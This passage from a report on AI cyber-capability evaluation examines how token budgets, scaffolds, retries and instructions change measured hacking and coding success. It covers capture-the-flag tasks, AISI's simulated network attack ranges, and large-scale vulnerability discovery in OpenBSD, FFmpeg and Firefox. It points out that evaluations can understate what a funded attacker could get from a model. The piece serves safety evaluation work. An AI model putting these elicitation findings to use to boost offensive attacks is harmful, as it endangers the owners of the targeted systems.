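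Evaluators don't need to repeat a test at every budget to see this. They can run it once at the highest budget, note when each success came, and work out what a lower cap would have shown:

score at budget t = attempts that had succeeded by t tokens / all attempts

Plotting this against t gives a capability curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, even with that scaffold.

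AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. To show why this matters for safety decisions, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Going from 2 to 50 million takes log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 doublings, so the gain per doubling is

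(30 − 5) / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points

At that rate, the model would reach about 35% at 100 million tokens and just over 50% at 800 million. The trend must flatten eventually because success rates can't exceed 100%, but an evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would see no sign of the later gains.

Tasks differ enormously in how much work they need, so each larger token budget lets the model solve more of them, and a steady rise in the score needs exponentially more computing. Böhme and Falk found the same relationship in fuzzing, probably for a similar reason.

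These runs have been inexpensive so far. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid less than $1 per run for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few. An attacker with one target could easily afford that, but an evaluator who wants ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would pay about $10,000 per model at AISI's average.

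AISI says the samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but not to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. If there were about 70 tasks, as in one version of AISI's suite, 8% is only about six tasks. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, which included compaction.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of attacks on encryption algorithms, offers only indirect evidence about token budgets because it limited time instead. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 16 hours per task instead of two, it solved 47 of the 49 tasks in one tier, up from 42. In another tier, which includes deliberately weakened versions of algorithms, it broke 75 different algorithms, up from 61. The paper concludes that the model used the extra hours to build and run attacks and did not become better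 at finding them, which fits the definition of latent capability well. However, in the second tier, 57 failures turned into successes while 12 successes turned into failures, which the paper attributes to having one attempt per task. Some of the 57 new successes were therefore presumably luck.

### Seven benchmarks under similar rules

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how widely the effect holds. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside hacking. All the models used the same simple scaffold with compaction. Each model ran each task five times in each of two conditions and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. The researchers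 also reused AISI's results for 71 capture-the-flag tasks, capped at 50 million tokens, and for The Last Ones, capped at 100 million.

For the five benchmarks outside hacking, the table shows the average improvement over the largest budget that published evaluations typically use. The last column divides the gain by the number of doublings:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
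|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

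Scores on TerminalBench rose more per doubling of the token budget than scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The total gain on TerminalBench was smaller because its budget rose by only about a third. HealthBench's score hardly moved, even though its budget rose 625-fold. The two large gains are the least certain, because they varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

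These figures depend heavily on the starting budget. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. Most of that gain came at budgets that published tests already allow.

McFadyen and colleagues also asked which curves had flattened by the end. They measured the slope over the last doubling, expressed as points per tenfold increase in tokens:

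slope = [score(cap) − score(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

and treated anything below one point as a plateau. By this standard, all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro gave mixed results. On HealthBench every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The standard is lenient, because a gain of 0.3 points from the last doubling is enough to count as still improving. A rising curve shows that the test missed something, and its steepness shows whether the amount was worth worrying about.

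### Why newer models gain more

On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newer of the ten models generally scored higher at 50 million tokens, and their scores rose more steeply with the budget. Both measures had a rank correlation of 0.94 with release order, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

McFadyen and colleagues split this progress into three parts by fitting a regression to the results. Between the oldest model, from April 2025, and the newest, from April 2026, they estimated these changes for a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty:

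- The chance that a model could solve the task in at least two of five runs rose by about 49 percentage points.
- Where a model could solve the task, its share of successful runs rose by about 22 points.
- The number of tokens that the model wrote to solve it fell by roughly three-quarters.

The last two changes help a model under any cap. A model that needs a quarter of the tokens is less likely to hit the limit on a task that its predecessors could already do. The first change makes a model more likely to hit the limit, because the newly solvable tasks tend to be harder, and on AISI's evidence longer tasks need larger budgets. This effect seems to be the stronger one. AISI finds that the gap between older and newer models widens as the budget grows, so a fixed cap most understates the ability of newer models, which are the ones evaluators most need to understand.

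There are exceptions. AISI notes that on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones tests whether an agent can keep going through a whole attack. The agent starts with access to a simulated company network and has to steal protected data from it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. Nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts.

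An earlier study, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, put the human time at 14 hours, not 20. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The person running the model needed no technical skill to do this. A 59% gain would take a model that averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to about 15.6 steps at 100 million.

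Better models raised the average much more than bigger budgets did. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. That is nearly a sixfold increase, while ten times the tokens raised the average by at most a factor of 1.6.

Even the best run in that study stopped at step 22. Those 22 steps are 69% of the total but would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole task, or 43%, because the remaining steps take longer. Counting steps therefore makes an agent look closer to finishing than it is.

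AISI found that a budget of at least 30 million tokens was necessary, but it was not sufficient, since the models in the earlier study failed with up to 100 million. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the task, in April 2026. Some weaker models stop making progress with plenty of budget left. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from these runs whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to manage such a long job.

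AISI now has a harder range than The Last Ones, called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

### Time horizons and the apparent pace of progress

A time horizon summarises many results as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI mostly uses 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, meaning it would succeed about 80% of the time on similar cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

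The estimated time horizon depends heavily on the token budget. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, the estimate at the frontier rose from roughly two hours to 14, and one recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to four hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports a similar effect in a study by Lyptus Research, where GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, so its hours are not comparable with AISI's.

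These gains are large, but they would be larger if tokens were the only obstacle. With 20 times the budget, the frontier horizon grew about sevenfold. It should have grown at least 20-fold if the tokens needed grow no faster than the length of the task. Models presumably fail many of the longer tasks for other reasons, such as a missing skill or an early mistake they can't recover from.

A shortage of long tasks could also distort the estimate. The longest task in the suite used in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is probably longer than anything AISI measured. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Two recent models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all six every time even with 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could barely improve their results on those tasks.

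The cap also makes progress look slower, because it shortens newer models' horizons by a larger proportion than older models'. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, at 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, AISI finds a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Making the 4.7-month trend 60% steeper would cut its doubling time to about 2.9 months, but the two estimates cover different periods, so this figure only gives a sense of scale.

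AISI knows that its low token cap understates what models can do, but keeps it for this series because it makes results comparable over time. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate horizons. The cap is reasonable for tracking progress, but the resulting horizons don't measure the longest task a well-funded attacker could complete.

### When more tokens do not help

AISI suggests that a larger token budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. An agent can't check medical advice this way, which may be why HealthBench scores stayed flat. McFadyen and colleagues also consider other explanations, including a lack of medical knowledge, a scaffold that didn't suit the task, and limits in the AI model that graded the answers.

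They also measured the effect of external feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Feedback gave a smaller but statistically significant benefit on SWE-Bench Pro. The difference was not significant on the other three benchmarks.

Without feedback, most runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. This accounted for at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third used up their tokens. A larger budget doesn't help a run that ends because the model treats its answer as final. The scoring was generous because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

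Both sets of hacking results come from tests in which the agent received confirmation when it succeeded. This is realistic enough for capture-the-flag tasks, because a recovered flag is usually easy to recognise. It is less realistic for attacks whose success the intruder can't observe, and success may not rise as steeply with token budget in those cases.

Spending tokens on new attempts sometimes improves results more than extending a single run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget. Using ten runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench scores that level off within a single run can therefore still rise when the model starts again, provided someone can pick out the best of the ten answers. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget added less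 than three points, and it made some results worse for a few of the newest models. The comparison did not include the hacking tests.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) worked out when it is better to start again. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program, where any solution can be improved. Their baseline was independent sampling, which means solving the problem many times from scratch and keeping the best result. If one set of attempts is ten times as large as another, it has a 10/11 chance of producing the better result, because every attempt is equally likely to be the best. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points, so independent sampling gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget.

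Several agents beat that rate at first, since they could learn from their earlier attempts. By 100 million tokens, all four had fallen below it, and starting afresh would have helped more than continuing. On the packing problem, three medium-length sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, which means they would get the better result about 82% and 88% of the time, respectively. These were not hacking tasks, but the results suggest that a single very long run can also understate what agents could achieve on the same budget.

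### The cost of each success

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost every attempt fails. It falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rises again as more of the money goes on runs that have already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on their difficult challenges, and AISI recommends looking for it when choosing a budget.

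The dip is a good guide to spending money efficiently, but it can be a poor place to stop a test for dangerous abilities. In AISI's hypothetical example, a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens means 40 million tokens per success. A 30% rate at 50 million tokens could take up to 167 million per success, if every run used its full budget. An evaluator who chose the 2-million-token budget would report 5% and miss the tasks that only long runs can solve. An attacker who wants to get into one particular network may be willing to pay about four times as much per success.

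In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured how the cost of solving 39 Cybench challenges rose with the spending limit. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of them with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. The average cost per solved challenge rose from $1.03 to $1.45, but the additional solves cost about $4.60 each. These costs per solve cover three runs of every challenge, so a single success cost about a third as much. GPT-5.5 gained little from the higher limit because it solved most of what it could for less than $0.80.

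A larger budget helped little in a test of defensive work, in which Kassianik and colleagues asked DeepSeek v4 Flash to investigate past attacks using security logs. Doubling the model's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The best models did well by choosing their searches carefully, and heavy tool use often went with lower scores.

Prices also differ widely between models. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run on a cyber range with Claude Opus 4.6. At advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. But on The Last Ones, V4-Pro made less progress on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. Seventy attempts would help an attacker much only if V4-Pro sometimes gets past the point where it usually stalls.

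## When changing the scaffold makes little difference

The gains in Project Naptime and Palisade's study were large partly because the baselines were poor. One gave the model no way to run a program, and the other let it remember only five steps. Evaluators in 2026 rarely start with such limited setups. Even a basic scaffold now lets a model reason, run commands, read the results and continue for millions of tokens. Several recent studies find that more elaborate scaffolds add little.

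### METR's test of commercial coding agents

METR measures time horizons mostly with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, which is about as simple as a scaffold can be, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Only the top-rated action runs.

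Many software engineers doubt that such scaffolds can match Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from these products rather than from better models. If so, METR's horizons could be far too short.

In February 2026 METR reported a direct comparison of scaffolds. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

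A bootstrap sample simulates a rerun of the study. The analyst draws results at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates both time horizons. Doing this many times shows how often each scaffold comes out ahead. The 50.7% figure means that Claude Code and ReAct were practically tied. For GPT-5, the estimate favoured Triframe, which came out ahead in the other 85.5% of samples. But if the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would still occur about 29% of the time.

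Neither percentage measures the size of the difference. METR's confidence intervals are wide, as it acknowledged in a reply to the essay, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage for either scaffold.

METR checked the most obvious ways the comparison could be unfair. Claude Code's score was still rising at the original budget of 8 million tokens, so METR tried 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. It also read transcripts of tasks where the commercial agents did much worse, and corrected some scores where the grader had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces. Earlier trials with three other models had also shown no major improvements.

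The commercial agents still had some handicaps. People normally use them interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could improve their results moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version tuned for Codex. METR doubts that the tuned version would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller gain could matter when putting an upper bound on a model's ability.

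The Opus 4.5 result is good evidence that a plain loop can be enough. The GPT-5 result is weaker evidence, because the scaffold that did about as well as Codex was Triframe, which is more elaborate. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that GPT-5 does worse in ReAct.

### Retries and time limits

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three newer models on 36 AI research and engineering tasks. Each model ran in Claude Code, in its own developer's scaffold and in the open-source OpenCode. When only the best of three runs counted, no model's average score differed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences were slightly larger when the three runs were averaged, up to 0.055 for Kimi K2.7 Code. The choice of scaffold mainly affected how consistently a model did well, and a few retries removed most of that effect. All the scaffolds were full-featured coding agents,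 so the study shows that good scaffolds are interchangeable on these tasks but doesn't show that a minimal one would work as well.

More time, like more attempts, can narrow the gap between scaffolds. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited TerminalBench 2.0 and repaired 28 of its 89 command-line tasks. On the repaired version, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own baseline scaffold, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 30 points higher. When the researchers multiplied the time limits by 32, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

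Codex had mostly made the models faster. At the standard limits, more than half of failed runs had run out of time, so a scaffold could score poorly just because it was slow. An evaluator who tried only Terminus-2 at those limits would have underestimated GPT-5.4 by 20 points, and could have recovered most of that by allowing more time, without building anything. Speed would still matter in an attack where defenders might notice the intruder, but someone searching a copy of a program for flaws can usually let the agent run longer.

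### Equal scores on different tasks

Two scaffolds can get the same score without solving the same tasks. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 software projects. An agent receives the code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, spending about $2 per task on each. Two were general coding agents, and two came from research on capture-the-flag tasks.

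All four scaffolds had similar success rates. But together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, counting each task that at least one of them solved. That is nearly twice the rate of the best single scaffold, which must therefore have solved a little over 9%. The combined figure would have been about 9% if they had all solved the same tasks, and could have reached about 37% if no two had solved the same task.

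An attacker who tried each of these four scaffolds in turn could have got twice the score from GPT-4.1 that any one of them gave, so an evaluator who saw every score stay near 9% would have been wrong to take that as the model's limit. Equal scores show only that the scaffolds are about equally good. If each had brought out everything the model could do, they would all have failed on the same tasks. FunFuzz reports a similar problem in its comparison of fuzzers, where it found failures that the other tools had missed.

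Some of the extra successes were probably luck, since using four scaffolds also means making four attempts. Wang and colleagues did not report what four runs of one scaffold would have solved, so we don't know how much the variety of scaffolds helped. The cause makes no difference to an upper bound, because GPT-4.1 could do those tasks either way, and a single run in one scaffold would have missed half of them. But it does matter to an evaluator deciding whether to spend money on more runs or more scaffolds.

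CyberGym also shows that other changes can raise scores a lot even when changing the scaffold does not. With the same scaffold, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of a 300-task subset at minimal reasoning effort and 22.0% at high effort. Another model, o4-mini, solved only about 2.5% of the full set, partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. METR would call this a "spurious" failure, and a different instruction might have fixed it.

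### Large effects and weak baselines

The strongest claims that scaffolds matter come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs the same models in different scaffolds and publishes their scores and costs. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed HAL's results for 18 models. Their first regression predicted scores from the benchmark and the amount spent, and it explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity.

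That ranking depends on which scaffolds and models are on the leaderboard. Adding a very bad scaffold would increase the share of variation explained by scaffolds, and adding a very weak model would increase the share explained by models. Most HAL comparisons are between a scaffold designed for one benchmark and HAL Generalist, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues stress that many of their results are relative to this baseline.

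The baseline scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites HAL results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software engineering, and 34% in HAL Generalist, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively. Both models are much newer than those in Project Naptime, so a strong model can still lose more than half of its score in an unsuitable scaffold.

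But a suitable scaffold can be simple. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gives results on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. The minimal mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, while the more elaborate OpenHands scored 77.6% with a Claude Opus model. The large losses with HAL Generalist are therefore consistent with small gains over a good minimal scaffold.

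In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) found a large effect and a small one in the same experiment. They gave six models office work to do in simulated email, calendar and document services. In OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, the models completed 0–8% of the ordinary tasks. When the researchers added instructions for using each service and a prompt with ten general rules, success rose to 39–63%.

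Without those additions, the models had to guess how the services worked. They made more than a thousand errors by inventing commands, and 39–65% of the runs ended within three steps. Li and colleagues describe the low scores as an "information floor" and not a limit on ability. Once the models had the instructions, switching from OpenClaw to a developer's own scaffold changed success by no more than 6 points. Without the instructions, the same switch added 4 to 29 points, because the developers' scaffolds included some of the missing information.

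The gain may be smaller on new tasks, since the researchers wrote the ten rules after studying failures on largely the same tasks used to measure it. Still, the result suggests that a model may fail hacking tests on unfamiliar software because it lacks a manual, a problem an attacker could fix by downloading one.

### Lower cost or a higher score

Some of the largest published effects of scaffolding are on cost. In the most extreme cases Gundlach and colleagues found, changing the scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold saving equals roughly two years of progress. But that saving doesn't mean the model could do anything new.

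In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two Chinese models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose scaffold solved 48% of the tasks and used about 28,000 tokens per solved task. OpenCode solved 50% and used about 1.1 million, roughly 40 times as many, though part of that difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. The largest gap in success between scaffolds was 8 points, or four tasks, with the other model, and it could have been chance.

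A scaffold that saves tokens raises scores when the test has a tight token budget. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two weeks of concentrated work on a scaffold for hacking tasks, which included changes to its instructions, command-line tool and handling of long jobs. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the new scaffold raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. It also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed.

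Some of AISI's ten points might therefore disappear at 50 million tokens, as most of the gap on TerminalBench did with longer time limits, but AISI does not report that comparison. An attacker with plenty of money could make up for an inefficient scaffold by buying more tokens, at least until extra tokens stop helping much. An attacker with a small budget might need the better scaffold to carry out the attack.

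### Models trained with their own scaffolds

Developers can train a model inside the scaffold they sell with it, then adjust the scaffold to suit the model. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, one of HAL's benchmarks, and suggest that joint training may be the reason, though they say they cannot establish this from their data. If they are right, independent testers would find it hard to match the pair's performance using a scaffold of their own.

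Claude Code and ReAct tied in METR's tests, and the differences in ClawsBench were small once the models had instructions, which suggests that any advantage from joint training is not general. The models and tasks differed, though, so joint training could still matter in some cases. Evaluators can guard against this fairly easily by including the developer's own scaffold among those they try. Criminals can use the commercial products too, so leaving those products out would not make a test more realistic.

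### Whether stronger models need less help

One might expect stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, because they can plan and correct mistakes without outside structure. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, recorded this prediction publicly before collecting any data, which made it impossible to adjust the hypothesis to fit the results. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that can require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question:

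- ReAct
- a scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress
- a scaffold that writes a full plan before it starts work.

The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service.

| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
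| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction held for the Claude models on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones. Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap in the study, with 56% in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with separate roles. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect varied between models, but not in the direction Starace predicted.

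The 28-point gap probably exaggerates how much the scaffold's design matters. ReAct had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Those two scaffolds had identical tools and gave Opus almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so the tools could account for much of the difference. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A written plan may help a model more without that reasoning, so ReAct might do better under normal settings. Counting the runs affected by the service fault as failures would also halve Opus's gap to 14 points.

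ReAct also did badly in a smaller study. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 simulated customer-service tasks, and ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for every model. The largest gap, 27 points for GPT-4o, came from only four tasks.

Both studies compare models available at about the same time, so they cannot show a trend. Since 2023, AISI has tracked how much better the best published scaffold performs on SWE-bench than a simple ReAct agent. The gap peaked in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and has since shown signs of narrowing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less, whether the benchmark had become too easy, or whether scaffold developers had not yet caught up with the newest models.

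The survey's SWE-bench scores vary less across scaffolds for newer models, mostly because the newer results leave out one weak scaffold. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the 33.6% came from the original SWE-agent, and the results for the newer models include only an improved version with more tools. With that version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0%, less than 5 points below its best result.

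Percentage points also shrink naturally as scores approach 100%. A scaffold that multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 takes a model from 50% to 60%, but another from 90% to only about 93%. Comparing odds avoids this problem:

odds ratio = [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the worse and better scaffolds. Going from 49.0% to 53.6% gives a ratio of 1.20, and going from 73.2% to 77.6% gives 1.27. Without the original SWE-agent, the figures show no decline at all, although the newer range mixes two models.

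The choice of scaffold can make little difference for a weak model and matter more for a stronger one. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested four scaffolds on the challenges from a capture-the-flag contest. With Claude Haiku 3.5, their scores were mostly similar and low. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average success rate was more than three times as high, and scaffolds with flexible tools did better than those with custom commands that the model may not have known well. GPT-3.5 Turbo's tiny gain in Project Naptime fits this pattern.

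Elaborate scaffolds probably have less of an advantage over good simple ones in software work than they used to, judging mainly by METR's result and AISI's trend. The HAL results for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 show no clear decline in how much a bad scaffold hurts performance. For hacking, there is too little evidence to establish a trend. AISI's gain of nearly 10 points is one of the few measurements on a leading model, and it is large enough to affect a safety decision. AISI warns that its time horizons, which it measured with a simple scaffold, understate what models can do with a stronger one.

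A better test would run the same few scaffolds, including a plain loop, on the leading models of each year since 2024. It would need hacking tasks that even the newest models often fail, the same tools in every scaffold, several attempts per task and budgets large enough that few runs exhaust them. The published results should list which tasks each scaffold solved. If stronger models depend less on the scaffold, the odds ratios should move towards 1 with each generation, and the scaffolds should increasingly fail on the same tasks.

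## Flaws found in real software: better models or better use of them

In 2026 AI models found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. If only the newest models could have found them, the ability was new and earlier tests had not missed it. If older models could have found many of them, the ability already existed, but people had not elicited it or had not used it on that code. Nobody ran the searches as a controlled experiment, so most published comparisons changed the model, the scaffold and the budget together.

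### Anthropic's searches with Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple setup. They put a program in an isolated container, ran Mythos Preview in Claude Code, and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask it to find a security flaw. The agent could read the code, run the program and test its guesses. They had each copy of the agent focus on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones.

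About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, including one that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. A flaw's age is weak evidence that only a new model could find it, since few people had tried earlier models on this code.

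Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports totals from the first weeks of its early-access programme for Mythos Preview. About 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but that only 62.4% were high or critical.

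### The Firefox comparison

The most quoted evidence for a better model comes from Firefox. In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers spent two weeks searching the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, and found 22 vulnerabilities (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified, about 12 times as many. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, compared with 14 of the 22, so minor bugs do not explain the increase.

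But the scaffold had changed as well. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits two main factors, models that were "a lot more capable" and much better techniques for using them. After the first reports from Anthropic, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing systems. It ran many copies in parallel and connected them to its process for removing duplicates, ranking bugs and shipping fixes. Mozilla first tried this with Opus 4.6, which also found many unknown flaws.

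To separate the model from the setup, one would need four counts, and only two are available:

| | Anthropic's two-week search | Mozilla's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 22 | No separate count |
| Mythos Preview | Not reported | 271 |

Mozilla's April figures are a clue to the missing count for Opus 4.6. Of the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed that month, 111 were found internally and were not among the announced 271. Roughly a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview in the pipeline, a third from other models in the pipeline, and a third from older techniques such as fuzzing. So Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 of the month's fixes (271 plus about 37), roughly eight times the 37 or so from other models in the same pipeline.

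This ratio is not a fair measure of the models either. Mozilla does not say how much computing each model received, and it may have used Mythos Preview far more. Other models had also started earlier, so some of the bugs they found would have been among the 60 to 70 that Mozilla fixed in each of February and March, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On the other hand, Opus 4.6 had already removed some flaws from the code before Mythos Preview searched it, which makes the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found more impressive.

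### When only one thing changes

Carlini and colleagues also report a comparison closer to a controlled test. They ran three models once at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. They graded the worst crash at each point from level 1, an ordinary crash, to level 5, complete control of the program:

| Result | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
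|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 150–175 at level 1, about 100 at level 2 | 595 in total |
| Levels 3 and 4 | One | A handful at each level |
| Level 5 | None | Ten |

If the older models' counts for levels 1 and 2 do not overlap, each model produced about 250 to 275 of these lesser crashes, or 42–46% of Mythos Preview's total. If the level 1 count includes the level 2 crashes, the share is 25–29%. Either way, the older models could already do a substantial part of the easier work with a single run at each point, and more runs would probably have added to it. They produced none at level 5. The comparison would be stronger if Carlini and colleagues had reported how many tokens each model used.

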